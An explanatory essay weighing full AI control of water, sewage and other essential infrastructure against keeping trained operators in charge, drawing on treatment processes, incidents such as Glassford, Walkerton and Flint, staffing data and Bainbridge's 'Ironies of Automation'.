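# AI control of water, sewage and other essential infrastructure: the case for and against

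## How a water or sewage plant is run, and what full AI control would mean

Water works, sewage works, power grids and railways are essential infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure quickly endangers a population. Automatic controllers already do much of the minute-to-minute work in them. In *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, an entry in the US government's O*NET OnLine database of occupations, 67% of the people who described the job called it "moderately automated". Some utilities now also let AI choose doses, flows and schedules. People disagree about how far this should go. Some would have AI run such plants entirely, including in emergencies, even if few people could still run them by hand. Others would keep trained staff in charge, or worry about the public depending on a service it no longer controls.

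### From the river to the tap

A plant that draws on a river has to clean water whose quality changes with storms. *How Water Treatment Works*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists the usual steps as coagulation, flocculation, sedimentation, filtration and disinfection.

In coagulation, staff add salts, often of aluminium or iron, that bind dirt and other small particles together. They measure the flow and the raw water's turbidity (cloudiness), pH and temperature. Many plants also measure the streaming current, which indicates how much electrical charge the particles still carry. Staff adjust the coagulant dose, and the right dose changes with the weather. The State of Oregon's *Standard Operating Procedures Needed At Surface Water Treatment Plants* includes procedures for the streaming current monitor and for changing the coagulant.

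Flocculation is gentle stirring that lets the particles grow into heavier clumps called flocs. Operators can adjust the mixing speed and sometimes add another chemical. The flocs then sink in a settling tank, where operators monitor the turbidity of the water that leaves and decide how often to draw off the sludge. Filters of sand, gravel or charcoal catch most of what remains. Operators measure turbidity again, along with the pressure lost across the filter. Their main decision is when to backwash the filter, which means flushing it by pushing clean water through it backwards.

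Disinfection usually comes last. Ultraviolet light and ozone kill germs effectively inside the plant but do nothing in the pipes beyond it, so staff leave a little chlorine or a similar chemical, called the residual, in the water. Idaho, for example, requires a residual of at least 0.2 parts per million in treated water, according to the text of the rule on the legal database Justia. Many plants then adjust the pH to slow pipe corrosion and help the chlorine keep working.

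### From the drain to the river

Sewage treatment relies on bacteria. After screening and a first settling tank, pumps move the sewage into an aeration tank. There, according to the EPA (the US environmental regulator), it mixes for several hours with air and with sludge full of bacteria that break down the organic matter. Another settling tank then separates out the sludge. Some of it goes back to treat new sewage, and the rest must be treated and disposed of. Operators measure dissolved oxygen, ammonia and nitrate, and adjust the air blowers, the rate of sludge return and the amount of sludge removed. Too little air stops the bacteria from breaking down the organic matter, and too much wastes electricity.

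Plants usually disinfect the water with chlorine before discharging it. Because chlorine poisons aquatic life, some plants then remove it with sodium bisulfite. The City of Santa Barbara's staff procedure, *Chlorine Residual Analyzer Issues*, explains that chlorine analysers help set the bisulfite dose automatically and that a faulty analyser can cause the discharge to breach the plant's permit.

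A drinking-water plant can stop for some hours while the town draws on its storage tanks, so an automated system can often safely shut it down and wait for someone. But sewage keeps arriving, and in a storm it can arrive faster than the plant can treat it, so shutting down a sewage plant may cause an overflow into the river.

### The layers of control

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment, as opposed to office computers. Engineers commonly picture it as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government security agencies, sorts the uses of AI by these levels.

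The sensors, pumps and valves are at the bottom level of a plant's control system. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small rugged computers one level up, read the sensors and switch the equipment. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* compares a PLC to a household thermostat, which switches the heating according to the temperature it reads. Above the PLCs is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software staff use to watch the plant and send it commands. Site-wide systems at the next level store years of readings and help plan maintenance, and the office network is at the top. According to the agencies, predictive models typically work in the plant's own levels, while language models typically work in the office levels, on data that the plant exports.

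Many of the roughly 152,000 public water systems in the United States have small staffs. Remote links let one employee watch a distant pump or receive an alarm at night, so the system may be controlled from a laptop at home.

A safety interlock is a simple, independent device or rule that stops equipment when a reading passes a limit, whatever the main controller commands. A typical example is a float switch that turns off a pump before its tank runs dry. Under the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* rule, a device may shut down a treatment process by itself, but a person must restart it. The board makes an exception for plants that treat only groundwater in processes closed to contamination. The reasoning is presumably that stopping is nearly always safe, while a plant that restarts itself before the fault is fixed could send bad water to the town.

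People choose the setpoints, which are the target values that the controllers try to hold, and decide which mode each controller runs in.

### One control loop, with numbers

A plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres of water a day and doses 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre uses 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, since one milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre. If impurities in the water consume 1.3 mg/L of that dose, 0.7 mg/L remains as the residual, and the operator makes 0.7 the setpoint. Every few seconds the PLC compares the chlorine sensor's reading with the setpoint and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump to close the gap.

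If grease coats the sensor so that it reads 0.3 too low, the reading falls to 0.4. The PLC then raises the dose until the reading is back at 0.7. By that time the true residual is 1.0, the dose is 2.3 mg/L and the plant is using 23 kilograms a day. The screen shows 0.7, exactly on target. The only signs of trouble are outside the loop, in the three extra kilograms a day and in any hand test that doesn't match the screen. *Compound Costs of Instrument Inaccuracies*, in the trade magazine Wastewater Digest, describes a similar case at a sewage plant, where oil and grease on the sensor's membrane produced low chlorine readings. Staff set the feed by hand according to the flow while the analyser was out of service.

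A lost signal does more damage. If the reading sticks at zero, no dose can raise it, so the PLC drives the pump to its limit. With a pump that can deliver 60 kilograms a day, the dose becomes 6 mg/L and the residual about 4.7. Over 18 hours the plant adds 45 kilograms of chlorine instead of the 15 it needed. A sensor that reads too high is harder to notice and probably worse for anyone drinking the water. If it reads 0.6 mg/L too high, the PLC cuts the dose until the true residual is 0.1, half of Idaho's minimum, while the screen still shows 0.7.

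The zero reading comes from a real case, described in *Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose* by Scotland's drinking-water regulator, the DWQR. In October 2018 the control centre of Scottish Water, the public water company, received low-chlorine alarms from a tank of treated water at Glassford. The operator who visited the site found that the dosing control had lost its signal from the chlorine sensor, and asked the control centre to suppress further alarms because an instrument was faulty and awaiting repair. The sensor was correctly reading 0.7 mg/L, but a scaling error between it and the dosing control turned that into 0, and the pumps ran at 90% of capacity, the highest output the settings allowed. Staff discovered this on a planned visit the next day, after about 18 hours of overdosing. Their handheld meter showed 2.2 mg/L, the most it could display, and Scottish Water calculated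 that the level may have reached 3.5 mg/L. The company had switched the dosing to residual control only the day before the alarms, because of another fault, and the control centre did not know.

Every automatic part at Glassford did what its rules required. A better dosing algorithm would have received the same false zero reading. A lower cap on the pump would have limited the harm. In the example above, a cap of 30 kilograms a day would hold the residual to 1.7 mg/L however wrong the sensor was. A learned model that compared chlorine use with flow might also have caught the fault within minutes, though a fixed two-line rule could do the same.

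### What operators do that no controller does

Choosing setpoints is a small part of an operator's day. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, operators inspect equipment, take and test samples, clean tanks and filter beds, and report results to regulators. They must also be able to run the equipment by hand when a power or electrical failure disrupts the plant. At small plants, one person may look after everything.

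On their rounds, operators notice problems that no sensor covers, such as a smell, a leaking seal or a pump that sounds wrong. They also take samples, which provide an independent check that the control loop lacks. ICPHD's *Operations Plan Requirements* (2025), from a county health department in California, calls for a schedule of hand samples for turbidity, pH, temperature, chlorine residual and coliform bacteria, which can indicate faecal contamination. Repairs also require physical work with tools.

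Staff also have to judge whether a strange reading reflects the water or the instrument, which is the judgement that failed at Glassford. The Government of Ontario's *Residual chlorine analyzers technical bulletin* gives the example of an analyser downstream of a chlorination point that shows less than 0.05 mg/L for 15 minutes or more, which may mean that badly treated water is on its way to users. Staff have to work out whether a calibration error, a broken probe or a power surge explains the reading, and should report it if none does. Somebody may then have to issue a boil-water notice to a whole town.

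AI could take over some of the tasks on this list. Learned models are well suited to spotting a failing sensor from its history, for example. Sampling and repair are harder to hand over, so even a plant in which AI made every operating decision would probably keep a maintenance crew. That crew would not necessarily know how to run the plant, though, and a visitor who saw them at work could easily assume, wrongly, that they could take over from the AI.

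### Four kinds of controller

CISA and its partner agencies define AI so broadly that the fixed logic inside a PLC can count as an AI technique. The argument over AI control makes more sense with a narrower definition that excludes conventional automation. Conventional automation, such as the chlorine loop above, follows fixed rules that people wrote and uses no learned model. It can adjust only what its programmer connected it to, and only in ways the programmer foresaw.

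A machine-learned predictor is trained on past plant data and produces a forecast, but it doesn't adjust anything by itself. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a model for a sewage plant operator choosing between two aeration plans for the next shift. The model forecasts ammonia, nitrate, nitrous oxide and dissolved oxygen 12 to 36 hours ahead under each plan, and the operator judges whether the difference matters. Engineers can also connect a predictor to the controls. Some modern programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run small trained models that flag anomalies or balance loads.

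Reinforcement learning trains software to control a plant by trial and error, usually in a simulation. The software receives a numerical reward for good results, such as clean water at low energy cost, and learns to choose actions that score well. It can then adjust pump speeds, air flow or setpoints continuously, but it may perform poorly in conditions the simulation left out.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI controller. They take in text and numbers, reason in words, and act through the tools engineers connect to them, so engineers decide what they can do. Depending on those tools, an agent might change a setpoint, open a drain, write a work order or rewrite the controller's program. According to *From Detection to Action* (2026), part of the appeal is that these agents can coordinate control actions without a large dataset for each task. The paper also notes that process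 plants still rely on human operators in unforeseen conditions. The operators must interpret incomplete evidence, relate it to the plant's layout and carry out a safe recovery.

In the experimental systems, engineers tend to limit what the agent can do. The language model in *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) receives predicted peak tank levels and estimates of the time left before a failure, then proposes how much to drain and for how long. Its instructions list the alarm thresholds, permitted equipment and forbidden actions, and the software tests each proposal with a what-if calculation. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) applies a language-model agent to a city's drains in real time to reduce flooding and sewer overflows. A language model can also influence a plant without being connected to it. In *Spec2Control* (2025), models turn written requirements into control logic, which then runs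 as conventional automation on PLCs and similar controllers. The test cases include a sewage plant, from its inlet works to disinfection.

It is uncertain how much any of this tells us about running a real plant. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) notes that water-sector language tools such as WaterGPT have mostly retrieved and explained established knowledge, which is limited evidence that small models can handle hard operating problems. In December 2025, the agencies behind the CISA guidance went further and wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can fabricate answers. Models have improved a good deal since then, but some of the agencies' other concerns depend less on the model's capability. An AI system may respond too slowly for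 a control process with strict timing, and an auditor may be unable to trace why it acted.

### The ladder from advice to full control

What an AI can do is a separate question from what its owner lets it do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which comes from inside a large company, has one five-level scale for capability and another for permitted autonomy, with unmanned manufacturing at the top. The agent's assessed capability informs how much autonomy it is permitted but does not settle it. K-water, South Korea's state water company, has its own scale. For a water plant, the levels are roughly as follows.

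| Rung | What the AI does about the chlorine dose | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a setpoint | Decide, and enter the value themselves |
| Supervised AI control, by approval | Prepares a change and waits | Approve or reject each change |
| Supervised AI control, by override | Changes the setpoint within limits | Watch, override when necessary, remain responsible |
| AI control with a person on standby | Runs the plant and raises an alarm when something is wrong | Answer the alarm and take over |
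| Full AI control | Makes all routine and emergency decisions | Nobody expects to take over |

The step to the last row of the table is the largest, though on an ordinary day a plant in either of the bottom two rows would look the same. Even at the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, a person is still observing.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together three situations: nobody on site, nobody watching, and nobody able to take over.

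Unattended operation means only that nobody is on site, and regulators have allowed it for decades under conditions. The 2012 edition of the design standards shared by a group of Great Lakes and Upper Mississippi states, hosted by the Minnesota Department of Health, set many of them. An unattended river-water plant had to shut itself down on every major alarm and stay down until a person restarted it. Operators had to be able to run all its equipment manually. A certified operator (one with a public licence to run such a plant) had to be on standby within reasonable reach at all times and visit at least once a day, and the utility had to store enough treated water to cover a stoppage. Before running unattended, the plant needed a trial of at least six months with a certified operator on duty. The department's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current.

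DWQR's *Strathyre WTW Disinfection Failure* describes a case in which the arrangement worked. On a Saturday morning in February 2023, the standby operator for a Scottish water works checked its readings remotely and noticed that chlorine had fallen to 0.28 mg/L from its usual level of about 0.7. He was already on his way when the control centre notified him. He restarted the plant, raised the dose and stopped the flow out of the tank. Nobody had been on site, but the operator monitoring the works knew what to do. Glassford had an operator next to the equipment, but the plant was effectively unmonitored because the control centre had agreed to ignore the alarms and the operator did not understand what the lost signal would do.

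To take over when a control system is lost, operators need manual fallback, which means the equipment, staff and practice to keep the service going by hand. When hackers tried to break into at least 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026, utilities shut down their control computers and sent people out to work the equipment by hand, Homeland Security Newswire reported. CISA and its partners want any AI-run process to be able to revert to manual operation or conventional automation. A plant could drop from AI to fixed PLC rules with nobody present, which helps if the AI fails but not if the PLCs fail or operators have had to switch them off.

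A utility can lose its ability to run a plant manually without ever deciding to, through deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine now does the task. An operator who gets rusty may recover with some weeks of practice. If the whole workforce loses the skill, it is harder to recover, because trainees learn mainly on the job under an experienced operator.

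## The case for full AI control

The case for letting the manual skill go starts with how badly people have sometimes used it.

### The Walkerton outbreak

In May 2000, tap water contaminated with the bacteria *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Campylobacter* made more than 2,300 people ill and killed seven in Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800. Dennis O'Connor (2002), the judge the province appointed to investigate, traced the contamination to Well 5 in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*. The well was one of three that supplied the town, and it drew on fractured rock only 5 to 8 metres down. A nearby farmer had spread manure in late April, in line with accepted practice, and 134 mm of rain between 8 and 12 May washed the bacteria down to the well.

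Chlorine should have killed the bacteria. Ontario's guidance called for a residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes, and O'Connor concluded that maintaining that level would, for practical purposes, have prevented the outbreak. But the staff set the chlorinators by hand, and set them low. Nine readings that ministry inspectors took at the wells during the 1990s averaged 0.27 mg/L. The contaminated water then used up whatever chlorine the staff were adding. It would very likely have used up even the dose that normally left 0.5 mg/L, so a higher fixed dose would not have been enough unless somebody also noticed the residual falling and responded.

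A daily reading would have shown it, but for more than 20 years the staff had skipped the reading on most days and written invented numbers in the log, usually 0.5 or 0.75. The foreman, Frank Koebel, visited Well 5 on 13 and 14 May and took no measurements. The staff also filled sample bottles at whichever tap was convenient and labelled them as coming from elsewhere. When the inquiry asked why, Frank Koebel said he "didn't need the aggravation".

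His brother Stan was the general manager. The province had licensed both men as operators for their experience, without an examination. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*, Stan Koebel did not know what *E. coli* was, and he counted a marketing course towards his 40 hours of required training a year. Frank had not taken a course on chlorination in 25 years. Both believed the untreated water was safe and drank it. Residents sometimes complained that the treated water tasted of chlorine.

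On 17 May a laboratory told Stan Koebel that its water samples contained *E. coli*. Two days later health officials, who were trying to explain why children were sick, asked him whether anything was wrong with the water. He said he thought it was okay. He was hiding that Well 7 had been pumping unchlorinated water for days because nobody had installed its new chlorinator. Officials issued a boil-water notice on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory confirmed the *E. coli* strain in a patient. O'Connor estimated that an honest answer on 19 May would have spared 300 to 400 people from illness.

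Supporters of AI control can fairly say that laziness, ignorance and fear of exposure all contributed to those deaths, and that a chlorine sensor has none of them. O'Connor found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak. He assumed the monitors would have had an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well round the clock and the town had two other wells. The Walkerton Inquiry recommended that Ontario require such monitors at all wells exposed to surface water.

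That recommendation is for a safety interlock, though, and Ontario's guidance had called for the monitors since 1994. Walkerton is strong evidence against relying on a conscientious person to take a reading every day, but much weaker evidence for a learned model, since a sensor and a switch would have been enough. Automation would not have solved everything, because an interlock that stopped any well without chlorine would have shut down Well 5 and kept Well 7 off, leaving the town with only Well 6 until somebody installed the chlorinator.

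### Too few operators

Even utilities with honest staff have trouble hiring enough people. In the American Water Works Association's 2026 survey of the US industry, 21% of employees could retire within five years and an average of 9% of jobs were vacant, according to Water News Network's *We Need To Attract, Develop and Sustain Skilled Water Professionals* (2026). Pay is one reason. Water and sewage operators earned a median of $60,020 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while operators and dispatchers in the power industry, who also typically start with a high school diploma, earned $105,080.

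WVTF's *Water plants looking to hire more operators* (2026) describes a plant in Virginia that starts trainees at $20 an hour. Its director, Caleb Taylor, has filled all 19 positions but said many utilities in the state had several vacancies. He doesn't expect AI to replace operators entirely, because someone has to notice a problem and step in.

Retiring operators also take their knowledge of the plant with them, such as the quirks of its equipment and the seasons when its water is hard to treat. EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) treats this loss as a risk to public health. A model trained on a plant's history might preserve some of that knowledge if the records are honest. Walkerton's operators falsified their logs, nearly always entering a chlorine level of 0.5 or 0.75, and a model trained on those logs would have learned the false readings.

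The national shortage of operators may be less unusual than it sounds. *Water and Wastewater Workforce* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cited a projection that utilities would have to replace 8.2% of their operators each year, roughly in line with other occupations. It found little evidence on whether unfilled jobs led to breaches of the law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects about 10,000 openings a year for 131,000 jobs, or 7.6%, so the rate does not seem to have worsened. The Bureau also expects the number of jobs to fall by 6% by 2035, partly because automated plants may need fewer people.

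Better recruitment might close much of the gap. CBS News' *Roseville launches training program to address shortage of water utility workers* describes a 16-week course in California that began with 11 students and has already drawn 36 applicants for its next class. But fewer than 60% of US utilities report fully funded training programmes, according to the National League of Cities' *Building a Resilient Water Workforce in U.S. Cities* (2026).

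### Very small systems

The staffing argument is much stronger for small towns. EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024), based on 2021 data, lists 49,738 US community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. Of these, 91% served 10,000 people or fewer, and these broke health-based rules at 1.7 times the rate of larger systems.

Staffing a plant around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time operators (168 hours a week divided by 40), which costs about $252,000 a year at the median wage, before benefits. That is about $2.50 per resident in a city of 100,000 and about $252 per resident in a village of 1,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems* also notes that these systems have few customers to pay for repairs and new equipment. A village will never staff its plant around the clock, so for most of the week its realistic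 choice is between good and poor automatic control.

Researchers at the National Alliance for Water Innovation, which the US Department of Energy sponsors, take the cost argument further. As rivers and aquifers come under strain, more towns will have to treat salty or polluted water, which requires more complex equipment and more expertise. Kris Villez, who leads the control research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wants such water to reach "pipe parity", the point at which it can compete on cost with water from ordinary sources. The sources vary so much that they "can only achieve pipe parity through automated controls", he says in the laboratory's *With automated treatment, affordable water from nontraditional sources can flow*.

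Villez's team is developing machine-learning software that adjusts how a plant runs as the raw water, weather and electricity price change. The team had demonstrated similar controls on a single treatment unit in Aurora, Colorado, and was preparing a trial on a chain of six. The software would decide whether to use all six to make drinking water or only a few to make irrigation water.

Peter Fiske, NAWI's executive director, expects factory-made treatment units in or near people's homes. He told a 2024 conference for customers of Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, that nobody could run thousands of small plants the way utilities run their plants today, Vermillion reports in *The dawn of smart, distributed water treatment*.

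Fiske is almost certainly right about that, since a unit serving 200 people cannot support even one operator. But neither he nor Villez gives figures for the cost of an automated small plant, and a trial on one unit is little evidence of what that cost would be. Villez's colleague Yarom Polsky notes that small utilities also have fewer resources to hire the experts who install advanced controls, so some of the money they save on operators would go to control engineers. Larger plants may save money too, as K-water has reported in South Korea, but they can already afford operators.

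Villez and Fiske also do not say that nobody should be able to take over. One remote team that watched several hundred identical units and sent out a van when a unit failed would fit Fiske's description as well as full AI control. The cost argument rules out an operator at every small plant but still allows a few skilled operators to be shared among many plants.

### A person who rarely acts

Supporters of full AI control doubt that a shared standby team of this kind would be much use, because operators get less practice as the AI improves. If the AI needs help once every two years and five operators share the rota, each of them takes over about once a decade, possibly at night, and with a problem the AI has already failed to solve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the point about practice in 1983, and people who want operators to practise more also base their argument on it.

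A standby operator can also do harm by overriding an AI that was right. Suppose such overrides cause *g* dangerous failures a year. Suppose also that the AI cannot handle *f* dangerous faults a year, and that the operator rescues the plant from each with probability *p*. The operator makes the plant safer only if *p* × *f* is greater than *g*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *f* is 0.1 (once in ten years), *p* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.03. Dangerous failures then fall from 0.1 a year without a standby operator to 0.08 with one. If lack of practice cuts *p* to 0.2, failures with an operator rise to 0.11 a year, and the plant would be safer without one. The value of a standby operator therefore depends largely on whether training can keep *p* high at a price utilities will pay.

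The two Scottish chlorine failures described earlier support opposite sides of the debate, since the operator at Strathyre rescued the works and the one at Glassford had the alarms silenced.

Supporters of full AI control would spend the money on safeguards that need no practice. A plant might have a second sensor of a different make, a hard cap on every dosing pump, a simpler backup controller and enough stored water to cover a shutdown. O'Connor reasoned similarly when he assumed that an unstaffed well would have an automatic shut-off. Some driverless metro lines also work this way, with nobody in the cab to take the controls.

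The weakness of this design is that it needs a safe way to stop. A well can stop safely, at least until the tank runs dry, but a sewage plant cannot. Making a sewage plant safe without human takeover would probably require large holding tanks or a second treatment line, which the small towns that most need to save on staff can least afford. Interlocks also protect only against the faults their designers thought of. The AI would have to handle the rest alone, so the argument depends on AI being better than an out-of-practice human at problems new to both. AI may well be better soon, or even now, but an uneventful record on ordinary days would not show it.

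### Lifts and telephone exchanges

Supporters of full AI control can point to two operating skills that people let go without disaster. Hardly anyone now has these skills or worries about losing them. Attendants once drove the lifts in large buildings and judged by eye when to stop level with a floor. Lifts that needed no attendant were available by the early 1900s, but many passengers distrusted them, and attendants remained common until the 1950s. Telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Automatic exchanges replaced them over most of a century, and the last manual exchanges in the United States closed around the early 1980s.

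The comparison with lifts is weaker than it looks. Since the 1850s lifts have had a mechanical brake that grips the rails if the rope fails, with or without an attendant. A lift that breaks down usually just stops. Its passengers know at once, other people take the stairs, and the lifts in the next building keep running. Badly treated water, however, can look and taste good. Walkerton's staff preferred the taste of the untreated water, and the first public signs of illness came about six days after the bacteria reached the well. Lift mechanics and firefighters can also override a lift's normal controls. The skill of operating lifts manually passed from many attendants to a few specialists, which is closer to a shared standby team than to full AI control.

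Telephones are a better precedent, because a whole country depended on the network and there were soon far too many calls to go back to connecting them by hand. In January 1990 a software error spread through the exchanges of the American company AT&T, and tens of millions of long-distance calls failed over about nine hours. Nobody concluded that AT&T should have kept a reserve of switchboard operators. Engineers who understood the software restored the network, and customers accepted a rare outage in return for cheap calls.

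A water utility could offer its customers a similar bargain if it stored enough water to last nine hours. The bargain is worse for sewage, because untreated sewage could flow into a river for all nine hours. Lifts and exchanges also ran on rules that engineers had written and could read, so they are precedents for conventional automation more than for learned models.

Precedents for automating an entire occupation are rare. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, the lift operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. In most jobs, machines took over some of the tasks and people kept the rest.

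### Flint, and what better control would not have fixed

Many water failures start with managers or politicians, and the usual example is Flint, Michigan. In April 2014, a state-appointed emergency manager was running the city to repair its finances. To save money, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River at its own plant. The plant did not add a corrosion inhibitor, a chemical that helps keep a protective layer on the inside of pipes. State officials had told the city it could wait for test results before adding one. Lead from old pipes got into the water, and residents drank it for about 18 months while officials assured them it was safe. The governor's task force later put primary responsibility on the state's environmental department.

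Better process control would have done little to prevent the lead contamination, because the lead entered the water in the streets and in people's homes, beyond the plant's instruments. An AI with full control of the plant would have held the setpoints it was given, and with no corrosion inhibitor to dose, its readings could have looked normal every day. Choosing the river and skipping the inhibitor were decisions about money and regulation, and people would still make those decisions under full AI control.

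But the people at the plant could not prevent it either. About a week before the switch, Mike Glasgow, who supervised the plant's laboratory, wrote to the state that the plant was not ready and that any water it sent out in the next couple of weeks would be against his direction, but the city went ahead. Flint therefore limits what we can expect from AI control, but it does not show that keeping trained operators would work better.

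Walkerton had failures of this kind too. The ministry knew in 1979 that Well 5 was vulnerable and approved it without conditions. In 1994 it called for continuous monitors at such wells but never checked which existing wells needed them. These monitors were ordinary equipment and would have prevented the outbreak, but nobody with authority made the town buy them. The ministry's 1998 inspection found *E. coli* in treated water, and it had not scheduled another visit when the outbreak came. After budget cuts ended government laboratory testing for towns in 1996, the province did not require private laboratories to report bad results to health officials, so the laboratory that found the contamination told only the utility. O'Connor called it "simply wrong" to hold Stan Koebel or his utility solely responsible.

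For the worst-run small systems, the evidence also suggests that control is only part of the problem. EPA's *Study on Intractable Public Water Systems Serving Fewer Than 1,000 People* (2022) examined 334 systems that had broken health-based rules for at least three quarters of each year from 2016 to 2018. More than 80% of them had at least one technical, managerial or financial barrier, and most had several. An owner who cannot pay for repairs is unlikely to keep chlorine sensors calibrated, and an AI controller is of little use without good sensors.

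Whether AI control could help also depends on the type of violation. About three quarters of small community systems use groundwater, and the largest share of health-based violations among groundwater systems, 36%, fell under the rules on chemicals and radioactive substances, according to the EPA. A system with arsenic in its well usually needs new treatment equipment or a different well, and adjusting the chlorine dose will not help. Systems that draw on rivers and lakes mostly broke the rules on disinfection by-products, which form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. Better control of the dose could prevent some of those violations.

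Automation could probably help most with paperwork. In the EPA's data, 90% of violations were failures to monitor, report or notify customers. Instruments that record and send readings automatically would prevent many of these failures and remove the opportunity to make up chlorine levels, although someone would still have to collect bacteria samples from the right taps.

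## The case for keeping trained people in charge

Many people in the water industry want AI to advise plant operators, or to adjust doses and flows within limits, while qualified people stay in command of the plant and able to run it without the AI. Operators can have command without that ability, or the ability without command. A licensed operator might approve every change but have forgotten how to work the filters by hand, or be able to do everything by hand but have no say over the AI. People who hold this position want operators to have both, and the best argument for it is more than forty years old.

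### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants, Lisanne Bainbridge discussed designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate the job. She pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and that these stay in the plant. Glassford's scaling error, which turned a good chlorine reading into a zero, looks like one of these mistakes. Designers can also automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with an odd assortment of tasks that weren't chosen to suit people. At a waterworks, the PLC might hold the chlorine steady for months while the operator waits to deal with a storm or a broken sensor.

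Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly, but with novices it swung back and forth around the target. She argued that physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from a clumsy adjustment. Operators are usually asked to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill.

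Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they mostly forget what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Nearly all of those staff must have retired by now.

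An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called at 2 a.m. has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

Operators cannot be relied on just to watch and call for help, because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Monitoring therefore has to be left to automatic alarms, with nobody checking the alarms themselves. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

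Even a perfectly attentive operator would have trouble checking the computer's decisions, because the owner installed it to make those decisions better or faster than the operator can. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. The earlier calculation about standby operators depended on *p*, the chance that the operator rescues the plant when the AI can't. If she is right, maintaining *p* costs more as the AI improves.

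### What she had evidence for

The claims about novices, attention and the burden of checking a computer come from studies. The other claims rest on reasoning, common experience and anecdote, including a story about a plant whose night shift switched the process to manual control whenever the managers went home.

The argument's most important step is from novices to lapsed experts, and it is one of the claims without a study behind it. The experiments compared novices with experienced operators but didn't test experienced operators who had stopped practising. Bainbridge stated without testing it that their skills deteriorate. Researchers have since tried to measure that loss directly, mainly in other occupations.

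The evidence on attention came from Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught most of them, so it is too strong to call sustained watching "impossible". The experiment also resembles work in a control room more than work at a treatment plant. *SPWRP operators keep water renewal running*, from South Platte Water Renewal Partners, a public sewage utility in Colorado, describes operators who spend most of their time out on the site, taking samples and looking for anything abnormal. The attention problem is probably worst for a remote team that watches many plants at once, and that arrangement is also what makes small plants affordable.

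Bainbridge cited an experiment, which Ephrath had reported in a 1980 talk, in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In a later study by Ephrath and Young, manual control worked better for a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better results in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

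The logical argument that overseeing AI is an "impossible task" is weaker for water than for many other jobs. An operator may be unable to say whether a model chose the best coagulant dose, but can measure how cloudy the water is an hour later. The argument still holds where harm is slow to appear, such as when the bacteria that treat sewage decline over several days.

Bainbridge did not conclude that engineers should automate less. She wanted plants to shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, she suggested heavily rehearsed manual responses that give operators more time. To keep their skills, operators could control the process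 by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea seemed laughable. She accepted that no simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies.

She also pointed out that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The greasy chlorine sensor in the earlier example is one such fault, because the reading on the screen stays on target while the dose creeps up. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology to find where her ironies persisted.

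### The December 2025 guidance

In their guidance for owners on AI in operational technology, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI or the wider system fails. Staff may also misread the AI's output, or miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. The agencies suggest training people to check the AI against another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

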